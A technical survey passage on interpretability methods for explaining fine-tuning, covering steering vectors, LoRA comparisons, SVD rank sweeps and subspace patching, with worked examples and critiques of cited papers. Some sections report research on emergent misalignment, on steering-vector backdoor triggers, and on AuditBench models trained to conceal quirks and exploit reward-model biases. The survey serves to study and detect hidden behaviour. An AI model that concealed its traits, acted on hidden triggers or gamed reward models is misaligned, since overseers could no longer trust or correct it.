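Emergent misalignment is the tendency of a model fine-tuned on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, to behave badly in unrelated areas. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, extracted vectors from models with this problem by averaging the difference between fine-tuned and base states over the tokens of each prompt and then over prompts, so that long prompts didn't count for more. They multiplied each vector by a strength $\alpha=3$ and added it to the base model while it read the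 prompt and wrote the first few tokens. The scores below are the percentages of answers to StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, that a judge rated both harmful and coherent.

| Model | Base | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Base plus vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.0 | 19.8 | 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.6 | 21.7 | 57.5 |
| Gemma3-12B | 2.9 | 1.9 | 11.2 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 2.2 | 0.6 | 20.5 |

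The recovered share is 118% for Qwen3.5-27B and 278% for Qwen2.5-32B. It is not meaningful for Gemma and Llama, because their fine-tuned models were slightly less harmful than the base models on these requests, and the vector produced misbehaviour that the fine-tuned models didn't show. Even where the rates are close, the answers differ. The fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B often worked irrelevant code into its harmful answers, scoring 40 out of 100 on a measure of this, while the steered model scored 11. The steered model also answered some requests that the fine-tuned one refused. An investigator who compares only overall rates would miss these differences, so it helps to check whether the two models misbehave on the same prompts.

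The strength of the vector is part of the reason. A strength of 1 equals the average shift that fine-tuning made. When Cao and colleagues varied the strength on Qwen3.5-27B, the rate was 0.3% at strength 1, 37.4% at 2.5, and 0% at 5, where only 4 of 313 answers were coherent enough to count. The near-zero rate at strength 1 isn't quite a fair test of the constant-vector account, because the fine-tuned weights act on every token and the vector acted only at the start. But the results at higher strengths are better evidence about how the base model responds to a strong intervention than about what fine-tuning did to it.

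Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, found a more extreme case of the same problem. They steered with function vectors, which average the outputs of selected attention heads over prompts that demonstrate a task. One vector made Qwen turn verbs into the past tense, and another made Llama translate into Spanish. The vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical change in state when a prompt's scrambled demonstrations are replaced with correct ones. At that length, they produced 54% and 82% of the effect of copying in the correct prompt's states from the steered layer onwards. At the length of the typical change, they did little, and so did copying in the correct state at the steered layer alone. Shih and colleagues chose these two settings because steering worked well in them, so the results don't show how common the problem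 is.

Another experiment used a model in which the relevant directions were known. The model had been fine-tuned to track a hidden state while reading a list of moves, and editing 16 directions at one token made it apply the next move to the edited state 80% of the time. A function vector produced the intended next state 64% of the time, but at most 13% of its squared length lay within those 16 directions. Similar behaviour is therefore weak evidence of a similar mechanism. Investigators should also report the share recovered with the vector at its natural size alongside the best share found by tuning its strength.

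### Vectors trained from scratch

Trained vectors usually perform better than extracted ones, as in the self-awareness table, because training optimises them for the behaviour. Wang and colleagues' trained vectors matched or outperformed LoRA on every task except the backdoor described below. Each vector was constant, but the researchers chose where to add it, using only the codename in the codename tasks and only the last token before the answer in the risk tasks.

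These vectors are a poor guide to what fine-tuning does. On the function task, Wang and colleagues repeated the training with different random seeds and got vectors with low cosine similarity to one another. The vectors also bore little resemblance to the obvious candidate, the average state for the real function's name minus the state for its codename. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) reports something similar for mathematical reasoning. Vectors trained at different layers performed about equally well, but by the time an early vector's effect reached a later layer, it was nearly orthogonal to the vector trained there, so the early vector does not simply turn into the later one. The choice of vector was more constrained within a layer, since two vectors trained to be orthogonal to the originals, at layers 14 and 15, both performed worse.

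Wang and colleagues tested a constant vector on a backdoor, a trigger phrase that switches a behaviour on. The model had to choose the risky option when the trigger was present and the safe one otherwise. Adding the same vector at the last token of every prompt gave close to 100% accuracy on new examples of the same kind, even though the task seems to require a vector that depends on the input.

Their tentative explanation is that the vector changes what the last token attends to. If the added vector shifts the query $q$ by $\Delta$, its score against a key $k$ becomes

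$$(q+\Delta)^\top k=q^\top k+\Delta^\top k.$$

The extra term depends on the key. Suppose ten tokens have equal scores, so each gets 10% of the attention, and $\Delta^\top k$ is 3 for the trigger and 0 for the other tokens. The trigger's share rises to 69%, and its contribution to the state now dominates. Without the trigger, the same vector changes nothing. In support of this, Wang and colleagues found that the backdoor stopped working when they restored the base model's queries at the last token in all layers.

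The out-of-context test was whether the model would report that it had a backdoor. Neither the vector nor LoRA taught it to do so, and both scored below the original model. Since LoRA failed too, the experiment doesn't reveal a limit of constant vectors. It does show that a fine-tune can add the same vector for every input and still produce behaviour that depends on the input.

### Comparing vectors, LoRA and full fine-tuning

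Mathematical reasoning is a harder test. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train either all of a model's weights, one vector at the end of each layer, or a rank-4 LoRA. The recovered shares below are calculated from their accuracy scores, with full fine-tuning as 100%. GSM8K is a set of school-level word problems, and MATH is a harder set.

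| Model; training and test problems | Base accuracy | Full fine-tuning | Share recovered by vectors | Share recovered by LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B; GSM8K | 29.3% | 86.5% | 88% | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B; GSM8K | 1.1% | 76.5% | 92% | 97% |
| Llama-3.1-8B; MATH | 0.8% | 27.4% | 80% | 88% |

LoRA closes most of the gap the vectors leave in the first two rows and under half of it in the third, although Sinii and colleagues conclude that it always closes the gap. For the instruction-tuned Llama, the vectors slightly outperformed LoRA when training and test problems came from the same set. Full fine-tuning isn't an upper limit either, since Qwen2.5-1.5B trained on MATH scored 44.5% with full fine-tuning and 51.4% with vectors. The shares may also overstate how well the vectors work, because an answer counted only if the model put it in a box. A base score near 1% could partly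 reflect a failure to use the box, and a constant vector should be good at instilling that kind of habit.

Even where LoRA does better, the reason is unclear, because its additions can vary with the input but it also has four directions per matrix and acts inside the layers instead of at their ends. A rank-one LoRA makes a cleaner comparison, since each matrix gets one direction and only the size of the addition along it can vary. Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, trained one on 1,000 worked solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, changing seven matrices in each of the 64 layers of Qwen2.5-32B. It recovered 73% of the gain from full fine-tuning on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, 86% on MATH problems and 90% on graduate-level science questions. The 27% shortfall on AIME amounts to three of the competition's 30 problems.

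The sizes of these additions varied widely from token to token. One component was active mainly at the word "Wait" and another at single-letter variables, which is hard to explain with a constant addition. When Ward and colleagues tried steering with the fixed directions alone, they needed more than 50 times the normal size to see an effect, and the model's output then tended to express doubt and start again repeatedly. They call the result inconclusive. It is consistent with the rank-one LoRA working by adding its directions at the right moments. But this LoRA was trained from scratch, so it shows how small a sufficient change can be without showing how the full fine-tune is built.

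### Predicting when a constant vector will fail

The average of the per-prompt differences is a good summary only if they point the same way. A convenient measure is the mean alignment,

$$\bar c=\frac1N\sum_i\frac{d_i^\top\bar d}{\|d_i\|\,\|\bar d\|}.$$

If all the differences have the same length, the constant vector accounts for exactly a fraction $\bar c^2$ of the squared shift, so an alignment of 0.7 leaves about half of it unexplained.

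Most evidence on whether one constant vector is enough comes from contrastive steering vectors. Each is the average difference between one model's states on paired examples, such as the same question followed by an answer that shows some trait or by the opposite answer. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* tested 36 datasets of such pairs on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Adding the vector moved the log odds the wrong way for about a third of the test questions, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. Steering had larger effects and fewer reversals on datasets where the differences between pairs pointed in more similar directions.

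Steering also worked less well where the two classes of states overlapped along the vector. The thesis measures this with the discriminability index $d'$, the distance between the class averages divided by the typical standard deviation within a class. If the averages are −1 and 1, a standard deviation of 0.5 gives $d'=4$ and almost no overlap, while a standard deviation of 2 gives $d'=1$ and a lot of overlap.

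The direction between two averages isn't always the one that separates the classes best. In datasets with heavy overlap, the thesis found other directions that separated the two classes completely. This would be evidence that the information was linear all along, and that averaging had picked a poor direction, only if those directions also separated held-out states. The classifiers were fitted to the same 1,000 states they separated, each with 4,096 numbers, and with so many numbers a linear classifier can separate almost any labelling of 1,000 points.

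Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended the work to six models and 38 datasets. They defined steerability as the slope of the log odds against the strength of the vector. The best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the average difference divided by the total variance within the two classes. Its correlation with steerability ranged from 0.69 to 0.82 within individual models, and was 0.74 across models after controlling for either dataset or layer. Mean alignment predicted steerability nearly as well. The number of dimensions the differences occupied was a weak predictor.

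To find out why, Bhattarai and Alhanai built artificial states from a known feature direction plus random others. The signal-to-noise ratio correlated strongly with how closely the averaged vector matched the true direction (a rank correlation of 0.91) and much more weakly with how many other features were active (−0.33). Steering plausibly fails when the average is a bad estimate of the direction. These are correlations on multiple-choice questions, and Bhattarai and Alhanai don't claim that separation causes steering to work.

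These predictors need care when applied to a fine-tune, because each prompt supplies a state from both models. Suppose fine-tuning moves every prompt's state by 1 along some direction, and the base states sit at 0, 10 and 20 along it. The base and fine-tuned states overlap almost entirely and the signal-to-noise ratio is tiny, but adding the constant vector reproduces the fine-tuned states perfectly. Mean alignment compares the two states from each prompt and correctly gives 1, so it is the better guide here. It ignores differences in the size of the shift, so it needs to be read alongside the share of the squared shift.

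### Direct preference optimisation as a steering vector

One theoretical argument says that a whole method of fine-tuning, DPO, amounts to adding a vector. Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *MetaSteer*, set it out before proposing an alternative. If the preferred answer $y^+$ and the rejected answer $y^-$ in a training pair are single tokens, then

$$\log\pi(y^+\mid x)-\log\pi(y^-\mid x)=h(x)^\top v,\qquad v=e_{y^+}-e_{y^-},$$

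where $h(x)$ is the final state and $e_y$ is the unembedding vector for token $y$. This is exact, because the term that makes the probabilities sum to one cancels out. The quickest way to widen the gap is to push the final state along $v$. For small changes, the argument continues, the trained model's state is approximately $h_0(x)+\alpha d^*$, where $h_0(x)$ is the base model's state and $d^*$ is roughly the same for every prompt. Jafari and colleagues credit this local approximation to Raina and colleagues (2025).

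The exact identity doesn't imply a common direction, as Jafari and colleagues point out. If "Sorry" is preferred to "Sure" in every training pair, $v$ is always the same, but a pair with "Paris" preferred to "London" and one with "7" preferred to "9" give unrelated directions. For longer answers, the identity applies only at the first token where the preferred and rejected answers differ.

There is a further gap, because DPO changes weights and not states. Take a matrix that adds $Wu$ to the final state, where $u$ is its input. One gradient step on a training example changes $W$ by a multiple of $vu^\top$, so on a new input $u'$ the state shifts by a multiple of $(u^\top u')\,v$. That is a rank-one change, whose size depends on how much the new input resembles the old one. It is close to constant only if all inputs share a large common part. Changes to attention depend on context in a more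 complicated way. If training alters the queries by $\Delta q$ and the keys by $\Delta k$, the score between tokens $i$ and $j$ changes by

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\left(q_i^\top\Delta k_j+\Delta q_i^\top k_j+\Delta q_i^\top\Delta k_j\right),$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. Every term depends on both tokens.

Yang and colleagues found that DPO reduced toxicity through small, partly opposing shifts across all the MLP neurons. The net effect was negligible in roughly the first ten layers and grew after that. This is only weak evidence against the constant-vector account, because the shifts at any one layer could add up to much the same vector on every prompt.

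Jafari and colleagues come closer to a direct test. They used DPO to train adapters on the attention matrices and compared the average shift for each concept with the contrastive steering vector for the same concept. The match was good for some concepts and poor for others, which makes any general claim hard to support. Still, as they acknowledge, a poor match with the steering vector doesn't rule out a different constant vector. The mean alignment of the DPO model's own per-prompt differences would be more informative, if the prompts are varied enough for the preferred tokens to differ.

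## Choosing a singular-vector basis and its rank

When a constant vector doesn't recover all of the behaviour, the natural next step is to copy several directions and let the amount along each vary with the input. Subspace patching does this with directions the investigator has chosen, usually by SVD. Using SVD requires deciding which matrix to decompose and how many of its directions to keep. Researchers have decomposed at least three different matrices, and "low-rank" means something different for each.

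### What to decompose

One option is to compute the basis from the fine-tuned model's activations. The investigator runs the model on $N$ prompts, stacks the states at one site as the rows of a matrix $H$, and computes $H=U\Sigma V^\top$. The first $k$ columns of $V$ are the directions along which the states are largest. These directions may not show what fine-tuning changed, because the base model's states are probably large along nearly the same ones. Both models have to represent grammar, topic and position.

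Decomposing the differences avoids this problem. The rows of the matrix $D$ are the per-prompt differences $d_i$ from the previous section, so whatever the two models share cancels before the SVD. The top $k$ right singular vectors form the columns of $V_k$, which replaces $P$ in the subspace patch.

Decomposing the weight change needs no prompts at all. For each matrix that fine-tuning altered, the investigator computes

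$$\Delta W=\sum_i\sigma_iu_iv_i^\top,$$

keeps the $k$ pieces with the largest $\sigma_i$, adds them to the base weights and runs the resulting model. A large model has hundreds of such matrices, so "rank one" here can still mean hundreds of directions in total. The decomposition also ignores which inputs each matrix receives, so a large piece may do nothing on the inputs that matter, as in the two-by-two example in the opening section.

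Some analyses centre the data by subtracting the average row before the SVD. For activations, this removes the average state, most of which the two models probably share. For differences, it removes $\bar d$, the constant vector from the previous section. Suppose the shifts on two prompts are $(3,1)$ and $(3,-1)$. Without centring, the top direction is $(1,0)$, with 90% of the total squared size. With centring, the shifts become $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$, and the top direction is $(0,1)$, with 100% of the variance. A patch along that direction alone would miss the shift of 3 that both prompts share. An investigator who centres the differences should therefore add $\bar d$ to the set of directions. A weight change has no comparable average to remove, because it is not a sample of prompts.

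### Size and effect

Truncated SVD is the best approximation in one specific sense. Of all matrices of rank $k$, it has the smallest total squared error:

$$\|D-DV_kV_k^\top\|_F^2=\sum_{i>k}\sigma_i^2.$$

This guarantees how closely the patch reproduces the shift in the states. It guarantees nothing about the behaviour.

Suppose fine-tuning teaches a model to answer A when the prompt contains a trigger and B when it doesn't. On four prompts, the states and the log odds of A over B change as follows.

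| Prompt | Shift in the state | Change in log odds |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger, short | (10, 1) | +4 |
| Trigger, long | (−10, 1) | +4 |
| No trigger, short | (10, −1) | −4 |
| No trigger, long | (−10, −1) | −4 |

The log odds change by four times the second coordinate and don't depend on the first, so a single direction carries all of the behaviour. But that direction accounts for only 1% of the variance, and the first accounts for the other 99%. A rank-one patch keeps only the first direction, so it reproduces 99% of the squared shift but none of the behaviour. The constant vector also fails, because the average shift is zero. An investigator who kept enough directions to cover 95% of the variance would stop at one, and might wrongly conclude that the behaviour isn't linear.

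If the score responds linearly, direction $i$ contributes $\lambda_is_i^2$ to the average squared change in the score, where $\lambda_i$ is the average squared shift along that direction and $s_i$ is how much the score changes per unit of shift. In the example, the contributions are $100\times0^2=0$ and $1\times4^2=16$. SVD orders directions by $\lambda_i$ alone, but the investigator can estimate $s_i$ from gradients and reorder them by the product. This takes little compute, but the new order is only as accurate as the linear approximation.

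The order of the singular vectors also depends on the scale of each coordinate of the state. Multiplying one coordinate by ten and dividing the weights applied to it by ten leaves the output of those weights unchanged, but could completely reorder the vectors.

### Running a rank sweep

The way round this is to measure the behaviour at each rank. A rank sweep has four steps:

1. Compute the directions on one set of prompts and keep another set for scoring.
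2. Measure the recovered share for a whole-state patch at the same site, as a reference.
3. Patch along the top 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 directions and so on, and record the recovered share with its interval each time.
4. Repeat each rank with several random subspaces of equal rank.

If the recovered share reaches the whole-state level at a low rank, a few directions are enough at that site. If the share rises slowly with rank, the effect may be spread over many directions, or it may lie along a few that SVD lists late because the states change little along them. A sudden jump, say between 8 and 16 directions, suggests the second explanation, and patching the directions one at a time would identify the one responsible.

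Random subspaces are a weak control in a wide model because they capture so little of the difference between two states. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) supplemented random subspaces with a stricter control, drawing $k$ singular vectors at random from the same SVD instead of taking the top $k$. This tests whether the order of the singular vectors matters.

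Intervening on a random subspace can have a large effect in a narrow model. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer transformers, with states of at most 64 numbers, to match brackets. A probe could read the distance between brackets from the states, but removing the low-rank subspace it used had almost no effect, while removing a random subspace of the same rank lowered accuracy substantially. In a state of 64 numbers, eight random directions capture an eighth of the squared length on average. Removal also usually changes the state more than copying in a fine-tuned model's values for the same text. The random control should therefore use the same operation as the real intervention.

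### Month arithmetic

In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What month is four months after June?", with offsets of up to 95 months. The model answered 36.3% of the 1,074 questions correctly. It made no mistakes when the month number and the offset added up to 12 or less, but did much worse on larger sums.

Earlier work found that the model represents numbers partly as positions on circles. On a circle of period $T$, the number $v$ sits at the angle $2\pi v/T$, so 3 and 13 share a position on the circle of period 10. Each circle lies in a plane of the residual stream, called a Fourier plane, which linear probes can find.

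Todd and colleagues fine-tuned the model in two ways, using only questions with sums of up to 24. The "task LoRA" learned from the correct answers and reached 71.9% on the full set. The "geometry LoRA" learned, without seeing the answers, to move the states at layer 18 towards ideal circles for the starting month and the offset, and it reached 73.3%. Both scores come from the best settings found for each method. When Todd and colleagues chose the settings using only sums from 25 to 36, both methods scored 62.8%.

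Both kinds of training made the circles for the sum cleaner. The fit to an ideal circle ($R^2$) rose by an average of 0.23 at the periods the model was known to use and by about 0.04 at other periods. The obvious hypothesis was that cleaner circles produce better arithmetic.

To test it, Todd and colleagues copied the fine-tuned model's coordinates in the eight supervised planes into the base model. The planes span 14 directions, because the circle of period 2 needs only one direction for each of the two variables. Accuracy rose from 36.3% to 37.3%, no better than with a random subspace. They then took the SVD of the uncentred differences between the two models' layer 18 states at the last token, and copied the coordinates along the top directions. The recovered shares below are calculated from their accuracy figures.

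| Directions copied | Task LoRA: accuracy | Recovered share | Geometry LoRA: accuracy | Recovered share | Random subspace: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.1% | 50% | 49.2% | 35% | 36.4% |
| 2 | 52.1% | 44% | 49.8% | 36% | 36.4% |
| 4 | 57.3% | 59% | 53.7% | 47% | 36.4% |
| 8 | 61.3% | 70% | 59.8% | 64% | 36.5% |
| 16 | 65.5% | 82% | 68.9% | 88% | 36.5% |
| 32 | 68.4% | 90% | 71.7% | 96% | 36.7% |
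| 64 | 71.3% | 98% | 73.0% | 99% | 37.2% |

Todd and colleagues state that 16 directions recover 91–94% of the fine-tuned models' performance. This figure is the accuracy with 16 directions divided by the fine-tuned model's accuracy, and the base model already scores about half by the same measure. The 16 directions recover 82% and 88% of the improvement from fine-tuning.

A linear patch along 64 of the 4,096 directions at this site recovers nearly all of the behaviour, while patching only the Fourier planes there leaves about 97% unrecovered. An investigator who had tried only the Fourier planes might have blamed nonlinear encoding, when the real problem was a wrong hypothesis about which directions mattered.

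The sweep also measures how the effect of a rank-one weight change spreads into more directions in later layers. The geometry LoRA made a rank-one change to each of three matrices in layer 4. At layer 18, one direction recovered only 35% of the improvement, and it took 16 to reach 88%.

To find out what the top 16 directions encode, Todd and colleagues grouped the questions by offset, by sum and by starting month. Averages by offset explained 64–73% of the variance in the differences between the models, those by sum 44–47%, and those by starting month 13–15%. The variance explained by offset and by sum overlaps because the offset largely determines the sum.

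They then replaced each question's coordinates along the 16 directions with a group average. Grouping questions by sum gave the base model an accuracy of 62.9% with the task LoRA and 60.5% with the geometry LoRA. Grouping them by offset gave 38.5% and 22.2%. The offset explains more of the variance, but the sum accounts for most of the effect. This real case resembles the four-prompt example but is less extreme.

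It also suggests why the Fourier planes failed. The patched planes encode the starting month and the offset, while later layers seem to rely on the sum. Patching the planes for the sum, which had also become cleaner, would be a fairer test of whether the circles matter. The supervised planes still mattered during training, since a LoRA trained the same way on random planes scored 28.4%, below the base model. Training on the supervised planes evidently improved the model by changing the states outside them.

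The sweep has two limitations. Todd and colleagues computed the directions on the same questions they used for scoring, but did not use the answers, so any overfitting is probably small. Accuracy also doesn't increase when a direction makes the right month more likely without making it the top choice. Measuring log odds might show a smoother rise, and would help to show whether the drop between one and two directions for the task LoRA is real. A drop is possible in principle, because a component can work against the behaviour.

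A second task produced the same mismatch between the directions that probes find and those the model uses. Llama-3.1-8B can learn from context to break lines at a fixed width, and it tracks the number of characters since the last line break along a helix. Todd and colleagues averaged the states for each character count and removed the three directions with the most variance among those averages. At a width of 150 characters, the average error rose from 7.6 to 22.5 characters. Removing the three directions that probes had identified as the helix had little effect at widths up to 150. However, training that pulled the states towards an ideal helix reduced the error from the base model's 13.5 characters to 7.3 when applied in the probe directions, and only to 13.2 in the high-variance directions. The best directions for changing a model by training may therefore differ from the best ones for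 patching or removal.

### Four components of a preference-tuned model

*Alignment Is Localized* (Chaudhury, 2025) makes a bolder claim from a smaller experiment. It concludes that training on human preferences is a low-rank process concentrated in the middle layers. The experiment compares Llama-3.2-1B with its instruction-tuned version on 80 pairs of replies, each with one that people preferred and one they rejected. The score is the log-probability of the preferred reply minus that of the rejected one. Copying the tuned model's full states at layer 9 into the base model had an average effect of 160.3, and copying a reconstruction from only the top four singular components had an effect of 161.6.

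Chaudhury computes the SVD of the tuned model's activations, pooled over all tokens and examples, rather than of the differences between the models. The four-component reconstruction then replaces the full tuned states in the patch, whereas subspace patching would leave the rest of the base model's state in place. The result shows that a very crude copy of the tuned states has the same effect on this score as an exact copy. It doesn't show that training changed only four directions, because the four may mostly describe what the two models have in common. A useful control would be to patch in the base model's own states, reconstructed from their top four components. If that also gave a score around 160, the effect would have nothing to do with preference training. Chaudhury lists patches with randomised activations and with a model's own activations as controls, but neither tests this possibility.

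The paper also gives two conflicting figures for the variance explained by the four components, about 15% in the text and 0.986 in the table. Both could be correct if the first was calculated after centring (subtracting the average state) and the second was not. If the average state lay within the four directions and made up 98.35% of the total squared size, the four could explain 15% of the variance around the average and still account for 98.6% of the total. This is a guess, since Chaudhury doesn't mention centring. If it is right, the four components mainly capture the average state, which carries little information about preferences.

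The size of the effect raises another doubt. A reply's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so general damage to the model can change the score whenever the two replies differ in length. Suppose a patch lowers the log-probability of every token by 2, and the rejected reply is 80 tokens longer than the preferred one. The score then rises by 160 without any change in which reply the model prefers. Reducing every state to a mixture of four directions could easily do such damage. Dividing each log-probability by the reply's length would be a simple check.

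Chaudhury acknowledges that the results come from one pair of models and part of one dataset. A sparse regression of the patching effect on the size of each layer's shift gave layer 8 a coefficient of −0.18 and every other layer zero, so larger shifts at layer 8 went with smaller gains. This hardly supports the idea that layer 8 produces the gains. The experiment is best treated as a reason to run a rank sweep on the differences.

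### Truncating the weight change

Truncating the rank of the weights has had one striking success, on AuditBench, a set of 56 models for testing methods that look for hidden behaviour. Each model has a LoRA adapter that gives it one of 14 quirks, such as offering only positive feedback to researchers from a particular company. Further training taught the models not to admit to their quirks. In the test, every matrix in each adapter was cut down to its top singular component, and the resulting model answered 15 prompts about any unusual traits. An AI investigator read the answers and made ten guesses, and the attempt counted as a success if any guess was right.

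The success rate was 85–98% for models that had learned their quirk from synthetic documents describing it, but only 18–38% for models that had learned it from chat transcripts demonstrating it. One proposed explanation is that the top component holds the quirk and the weaker components hold the training to conceal it. In an adapter trained on documents, most matrices had a stable rank between 1 and 2, where

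$$\text{stable rank}=\frac{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}.$$

The two-by-two matrix in the opening section, with squared singular values of 40 and 10, has a stable rank of 1.25. Adapters trained on transcripts were less concentrated, which fits the explanation but doesn't confirm it.

At least part of the gap has a simpler explanation. Even before the concealment training, models trained on documents confessed 59% of the time and models trained on transcripts only 10.5%. A model that never learned to describe its quirk would probably fail this test at any rank. The test measures whether the model reveals its quirk, so its success rates don't show how much of the quirk survives truncation.

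A model trained to exploit 52 supposed biases of reward models, the systems that score answers during training, needed more components. The investigator identified none of the biases with rank-one matrices and three with rank-two matrices. With rank three, it again identified three and also suspected that reward models were involved. This brief trial on one model fits the idea that several behaviours take up several components, but it left most of the biases unidentified at all three ranks.

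Even when the leading weight directions carry a behaviour, they may not be specific to it. Ponkshe and colleagues used SVD to find the leading directions of the weight changes that had made five small Llama and Qwen models safer. They then fine-tuned the safer models further, on mathematics or on harmful answers, and kept only the part of this new weight change that lay within the leading directions. For both kinds of training, the leading directions contained no more of the new change than random directions did. But keeping the part within them tended to preserve more of the new skill or harmfulness than keeping an equally large part in random directions.

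The advantage of the top directions is modest. On Llama-3.2-1B, the safer model had a harmfulness score of 2.80 on a scale from 1 to 5, and full fine-tuning on harmful answers raised it to 4.07. Keeping only the part of the change that lies in the top three quarters of the directions gave 3.66, compared with 3.55 and 3.56 for the two random controls. On a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, randomly drawn singular vectors scored slightly higher than the top ones, at 1.92 against 1.90.

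Ponkshe and colleagues also compared the leading subspaces of different weight changes directly. If $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ hold the leading directions of two changes, with $k_1$ and $k_2$ columns, the overlap is

$$\frac{\|Q_1^\top Q_2\|_F^2}{\min(k_1,k_2)}.$$

The overlap score is 0 for subspaces at right angles and 1 when one contains the other. Two planes that share one axis and are otherwise at right angles score 0.5. All the pairs overlapped more than chance would predict. The strongest overlap was between the mathematics and harmful changes in one comparison, and between the mathematics and safety changes in another. If the safety and harmful changes both acted on a dedicated set of safety directions, one might expect those two to overlap most.

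Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that almost any update along the leading directions has a strong effect. This evidence doesn't establish their broader claim that safety isn't linearly separable from other abilities. The comparison gives more importance to directions along which training moved the weights further, so it could miss a direction that matters only for safety but along which the weights moved little, just as SVD lists the important direction last in the four-prompt example. Even so, the narrower conclusion means that if a truncated weight change recovers a behaviour, the investigator should check what else it changes before calling the retained directions specific to that behaviour.

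### Flat spectra

A spectrum here is the list of a matrix's singular values in order of size, and it is flat when they are all similar. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (Zheng, Chambon and colleagues, 2026) describes a weight difference whose spectrum looks nearly flat. The difference is between two fine-tuned copies of a 32-billion-parameter model, not between a base model and its fine-tune. Both copies were trained with reinforcement learning to solve programming problems, but one had to pass every test and the other only the tests with small inputs, which slow programs can also pass. The two solved about the same number of hard problems, but more of the leniently trained copy's failures were due to slow programs, and more of the strictly trained copy's were due to wrong ones.

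Within each layer, the top ten singular values explain only 10–19% of the squared difference between the two models' weights. The difference is also spread almost evenly across the 64 layers, apart from the first two. The change in behaviour, however, comes mainly from the middle layers. Swapping layers 16 to 47 between the models transferred the entire shift from one kind of failure to the other, and swapping only layers 24 to 31, an eighth of the network, transferred about half. Swapping the first and last 16 layers had almost no effect.

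The behaviour also changed smoothly when Zheng and colleagues multiplied the whole weight difference by a factor $\alpha$ and added it to the leniently trained model, so that $\alpha=0$ gives that model and $\alpha=1$ the strictly trained one. As $\alpha$ increased, the model wrote fewer slow programs and more wrong ones. This trend continued below $\alpha=0$ and above $\alpha=1$, and the overall rate of solved problems stayed nearly level between $\alpha=-0.5$ and $\alpha=1.5$. The difference is a single direction in the space of all weights, although each matrix within it has a high rank.

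If the spectrum were completely flat, with 5,000 equal singular values, the top ten would explain 0.2% of the matrix's squared Frobenius norm. In the weight difference they explain 10–19%, at least 50 times as much, so it has a distinct set of large components and a very long tail. The spectrum can't show whether the large components would produce the behaviour by themselves, but running the model with the weight difference truncated to those components would.

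A truly flat spectrum implies that no low-rank matrix comes close to the full weight change. It also makes the individual singular vectors meaningless, so there is little point in interpreting them one by one. In the extreme case of the identity matrix, any orthonormal basis is a valid choice of singular vectors, and a small change in training could produce completely different ones.

A behaviour can depend on only a few directions even when the weight change has a flat spectrum. For example, if a weight change consists of 1,000 equally large pieces and only one of them affects the behaviour, that piece accounts for 0.1% of the squared size but all of the effect. A flat spectrum also doesn't suggest nonlinear encoding, since every matrix is linear whatever its spectrum.

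A weight change with a flat spectrum can still produce a nearly constant shift in the states. For example, $\Delta W=0.1\,I$ has a flat spectrum and shifts the inputs $(10,1)$ and $(10,-1)$ by $(1,0.1)$ and $(1,-0.1)$. A constant vector accounts for 99% of the squared size of these shifts because the inputs share a large component. When the weight spectrum is flat, the investigator should therefore decompose the differences in the states before giving up on a small set of directions. If their spectrum is also flat, and the rank sweep climbs slowly towards the whole-state result, a small but decisive direction could still exist, but finding it would take a method that selects directions by their effect on the output, such as DAS.

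## Checking that a recovered effect belongs to the network

Because DAS selects directions by their effect on the output, it can produce the behaviour through a mechanism that the fine-tuned model doesn't use. The recovered share is then too high and hides behaviour that remains unexplained. Suppose copying the whole state at a site recovers 70% of a behaviour, and copying one trained direction at the same site recovers 100%. The direction is only part of the state, so the extra 30% must come from the choice of direction. The 100% figure is therefore not evidence that the explanation is complete.

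### Joining a disconnected direction to a dormant one

Makelov and colleagues explain how a patch can have an effect that the network doesn't produce by itself. For example, a state might have two coordinates. Fine-tuning changes the first, but no later layer uses it, so it is causally disconnected. Later layers add the second to the log odds of the behaviour, but fine-tuning leaves it at zero, so it is dormant. The base state is $(0,0)$ and the fine-tuned state is $(2,0)$. Copying either coordinate or both from one state to the other leaves the log odds unchanged.

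The difference between the states is $(2,0)$, which has component $\sqrt2$ along the diagonal $v=(1,1)/\sqrt2$. Patching along $v$ therefore adds $\sqrt2\,v=(1,1)$, and the log odds rise by 1. The states differ only in the first coordinate, which has no effect on the log odds, but the patch also changes the second, which fine-tuning left unchanged. Makelov and colleagues prove that an equal mixture of the two directions, like this one, has the largest effect, so a method that searches for large effects will tend to find it.

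MLP layers are a likely place for this because the matrix that maps neuron activity back to the residual stream discards most directions. In GPT-2 Small, it turns 3,072 neurons into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on later layers. Makelov and colleagues tested the model on the kind of sentence about John and Mary that Miller and colleagues used, where the right answer is the name that appears only once. The model relies partly on the order of the two names, and the researchers trained DAS to find a direction that carries this order, once in the neurons of the layer 8 MLP, which earlier work had found unimportant for the task, and once in the residual stream after layer 8. The figures below show how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. At 100% the preference is gone, and above that it reverses.

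| Copied from the other sentence | Layer 8 MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | −8% | 123.6% |
| Trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Trained direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

In the MLP, intervening on the trained direction has a far larger effect than intervening on the whole state, and most of that effect disappears when the direction's disconnected part is removed. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. They regard the residual-stream direction as faithful to the model's computation because it keeps most of its effect without its disconnected part and fits the results of other experiments on the circuit.

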